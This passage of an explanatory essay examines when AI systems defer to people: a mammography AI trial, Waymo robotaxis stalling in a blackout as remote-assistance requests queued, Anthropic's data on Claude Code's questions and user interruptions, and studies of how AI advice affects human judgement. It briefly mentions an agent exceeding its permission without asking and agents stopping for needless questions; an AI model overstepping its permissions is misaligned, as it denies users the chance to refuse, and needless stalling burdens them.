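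Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the true difference could be anywhere between 35% fewer and 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI would raise the rate by no more than 20%, and the upper estimate of 18% was just under that limit. The trial therefore shows that dropping most second readings did little or no harm when radiologists had the program's help, but it does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

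The higher share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Without AI, most of the 76 would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have harmed the woman. The trial can't yet show how many there were of each kind. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison only as a description.

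The rule in this trial assigns radiologists according to how suspicious a mammogram looks, whereas some other rules send a person the cases a machine is unsure about. An obvious tumour leaves little uncertainty, but the mammogram gets a 10 and two radiologists read it. Chow's rule for the character-reading machine would let the program decide such a case alone. If the woman moved and part of the image is blurred, the program may find nothing suspicious and give it a 2. Only one radiologist then reads the image, even though the blur makes the score unreliable.

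For screening, suspicion is still a sensible guide. Missing a cancer is much worse than reading a mammogram twice, so a second reading is worthwhile even when cancer is unlikely. Cancer is also so rare that suspicion and doubt usually rise together. Even if the top-scoring tenth of the mammograms contained every cancer found in the AI group, only about 6% of the women in that tenth would have had cancer. Most high scores therefore mark uncertain cases, and most low scores mark easy ones. The exceptions are images that the program reads badly, which a suspicion score can't identify.

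The trial also doesn't show how much the sorting contributed, because the radiologists had the program's marks too. The marks may have led them to the extra cancers, while the sorting only saved time. A third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks, would have shown whether dropping the second reading meant finding fewer cancers.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

A car at a junction needs a decision much sooner than a mammogram, which a radiologist can leave until the next morning. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. A Waymo car is designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote operator to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for a reply.

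Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its first full account of the outage, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation, replies fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, a more detailed timeline. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff had to collect it. Waymo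 adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

City officials describe more serious effects. In January, a Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo's written answer three weeks later mentioned only two cars that first responders had moved by hand. A city hearing in March revealed that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to SFCTA, the local transport authority. A dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on hold to the company's hotline for first responders (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)), and the city's dispatchers had called it 31 times in all (KTVU's *Waymo faces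 scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

The company's figures for the number of cars look more reliable. SFCTA and KQED both write that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but they seem to have confused stops with cars. If 829 cars made 1,593 stops, each car stopped about twice on average.

Waymo told the hearing that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. One operator for every 43 cars may be enough if the cars need help at different times. If all 70 operators were on duty and each took 30 seconds to answer a request, together they could answer 140 requests a minute.

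| 800 requests arrive | Requests per minute | Longest wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over an hour | 13 | About 30 seconds |
| All at the same moment | 800 | About 6 minutes |

The operators do the same amount of work in both cases. But when all the requests arrive together, only 280 cars have an answer after two minutes, and the other 520 are still blocking the road. To answer everyone within 30 seconds, the company would need 800 operators, nearly all of them idle on an ordinary day. Insurers have a similar problem when one wrong probability affects every policy they have sold.

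The example understates the real system's difficulties, because a car that got its answer soon came to another dark traffic light and might ask again. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard if they handle every car as a separate case.

A car at a junction cannot detect that hundreds of others are sending the same request, but the company can. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The company suspended its service almost six hours after the first lights failed, which supports his view, although requests had exceeded their usual level for only about an hour of that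 time.

Waymo could have had its cars request fewer confirmations as the queue grew, as in Saketos and colleagues' rule for busy experts. Cars would then cross some junctions without a check they would otherwise have requested, which is acceptable only if the check seldom changes what the car does. The checks may seldom have changed anything that day. The cars crossed thousands of dark signals, but Waymo's answer to the regulator does not include how often an operator told a car to stay where it was. If operators nearly always said yes, their answers had little value, while each wait blocked a street. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

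Waymo's main fix lets staff answer many cars' requests at once by marking an area as blacked out, which tells every car there that the power is out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The company has also set up an alert for sudden jumps in requests about them.

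Marking an area for the whole fleet is better than hiring hundreds of operators, because one answer reaches every car. But if someone marks the wrong area, every car in it will drive less cautiously at the same time. The mark also resolves only the uncertainty that the cars share, so each car still has to predict whether a cyclist is about to cross.

The city's supervisors were not satisfied. At the hearing, the company did not say how many extra staff it had hired for emergencies, and it would not commit to linking its software to the fire department's notices about streets to avoid. A state law was due to require such companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

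### When a coding agent stops to ask

A coding agent usually asks the person who gave it the task, so its questions seldom wait in a queue, but each one interrupts that person's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops to ask for clarification and how often its users interrupt it.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask the user questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Overall, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons for each, which Anthropic used Claude to identify from separate samples of stops and interruptions.

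| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
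| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their minds about the task | 5% |

Only about one stop in eight was about an unclear request. The most common reason for stopping resembles the dilemma of the Israeli officers torn between two plans. Some of these stops probably concerned a real preference, such as whether the user preferred simple code or fast code. In others, the agent may have handed the user a technical choice it could have made just as well itself. The category doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

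Some interruptions in the largest group may have happened because Claude Code failed to ask a question. When a user breaks in to explain how the company's database works, the agent has probably been guessing about it. But the group also includes simple corrections of the agent's mistakes, so we can't use its size to count the questions the agent should have asked.

Anthropic takes the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It concedes that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the results. A simpler explanation is that complex tasks tend to have more steps, so even an agent that asked at random would ask more often in them. With a 1% chance of asking a question at each step, it would ask at least one in about 10% of ten-step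 tasks and 26% of thirty-step tasks.

A better test would check whether the answer to each question changed the agent's next steps, which would make the question worth asking, and whether it came so late that the agent had to throw away an hour's work. Gulati and colleagues' experiments with delayed information show how much timing can matter. Unlike those experiments, Anthropic's figures come from real work, but they measure only how often the agent asked. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own model as the judge, and it says privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the conversations to check the model's judgments.

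Users change how they supervise an AI agent as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every action to watching for trouble. This is plausible, because someone who approves each action in advance has less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which lead to more interruptions regardless of the user's experience. People who give up on the agent early never reach 750 sessions, so the two groups may also have differed from the start.

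Anthropic also examined how other companies use its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. People therefore supervise less where mistakes are harder to foresee, partly because they don't want to approve hundreds of steps. But the company estimates that only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be reversed. If an agent could recognise these actions, asking before each one would mean one question in every 125 actions.

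A rule to ask before such actions also works only if the agent follows it. If the agent exceeds its permission without asking, the user loses the chance to refuse.

### What advice does to the person who receives it

Handing a decision to a person helps only if she uses her own judgement, which may be harder once she has seen an AI's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, which the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

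In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people with it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the second study, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and everyone rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Average confidence |
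|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Without the AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right. With the AI and no money at stake, they were right about a third as often and felt about two and a half times as sure. With money at stake, they were right about half as often and felt nearly twice as sure. (The abstract by Marcoccia and colleagues mentions only the smaller rise in confidence.)

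Fewer people declined in this study than in the first two, even without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for a confidence rating had encouraged guessing, so they left the rating out of the third study and reminded people of the money before each question. With money at stake, 41% of people then declined without AI and 8% declined with it.

People in that study lost money by not saying "I don't know" more often. A wrong answer cost as much as a right answer earned, and declining to answer cost nothing, so people should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. Those without the AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. Those with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

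People were more careful when money was at stake. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. The researchers had predicted that money would have less effect on people's willingness to decline to answer when they had access to AI, but none of the three studies that tested this clearly showed it. In the last of those studies, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many web searches. When no money was at stake, only 1% of answers were "I don't know", compared with 35% without AI.

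Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. But the participants couldn't have known that. People who have found AI models right about most things have a reason to trust one about a film, and newer models got most of these questions right when the researchers tried them. Someone who reads an apparently good answer also has more evidence than before, so she can reasonably decline less often. To show that people give up their doubts too easily, the researchers would need to vary how reliable the AI is and see whether people notice. They accept that nobody has yet tested what happens when the advice is usually right.

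The drop in right answers is harder to defend. Some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out because the AI gave a different one. This matters for any system that hands cases to people. A system that learns from a radiologist's record of reading scans without AI may wrongly estimate how well she reads them when she can see the AI's answer.

Doctors seem to be more selective. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw the answer chosen by a language model called CORA and the passages it cited from medical texts. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change her own.

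Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The next table covers the cases in which only CORA or only the physician was right at first.

| | Physician thought a passage supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: she changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
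| CORA wrong, physician right: she kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost always resisted bad advice when the evidence for it looked weak, but gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when the evidence looked good. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage about the right disease can make a wrong answer look well founded without proving it.

Their figures also show that the physicians made the opposite mistake more often. They rejected CORA's advice in 61 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and followed it in only 17 cases where it was wrong and they were right. (In the other six harmful changes, CORA had agreed with the physician's first answer, so its choice can't have misled her.) CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 cases. If the physicians had copied it every time, they would have scored about five points higher.

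That isn't a good argument for copying CORA's answers, because the researchers left out questions for which it could not find enough evidence, and it might do worse on the cases that reach a clinic. Copying would also give the wrong answer in the 31 cases where a physician was right to reject its advice. Even so, a campaign to make doctors more sceptical of AI could lower their accuracy unless it also helped them recognise which advice was wrong.

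The effect of the citations is less certain than the table suggests. The most worrying figure is based on only 23 decisions. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already doubted her own choice may have been readier to find support for the alternative. Her doubt would then explain both the rating and the change of mind. Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that pair right and wrong answers with good evidence, evidence that is merely on the topic, and no evidence. The physicians also had to answer every question, so the study can't show whether advice makes doctors less willing to say that they don't know.
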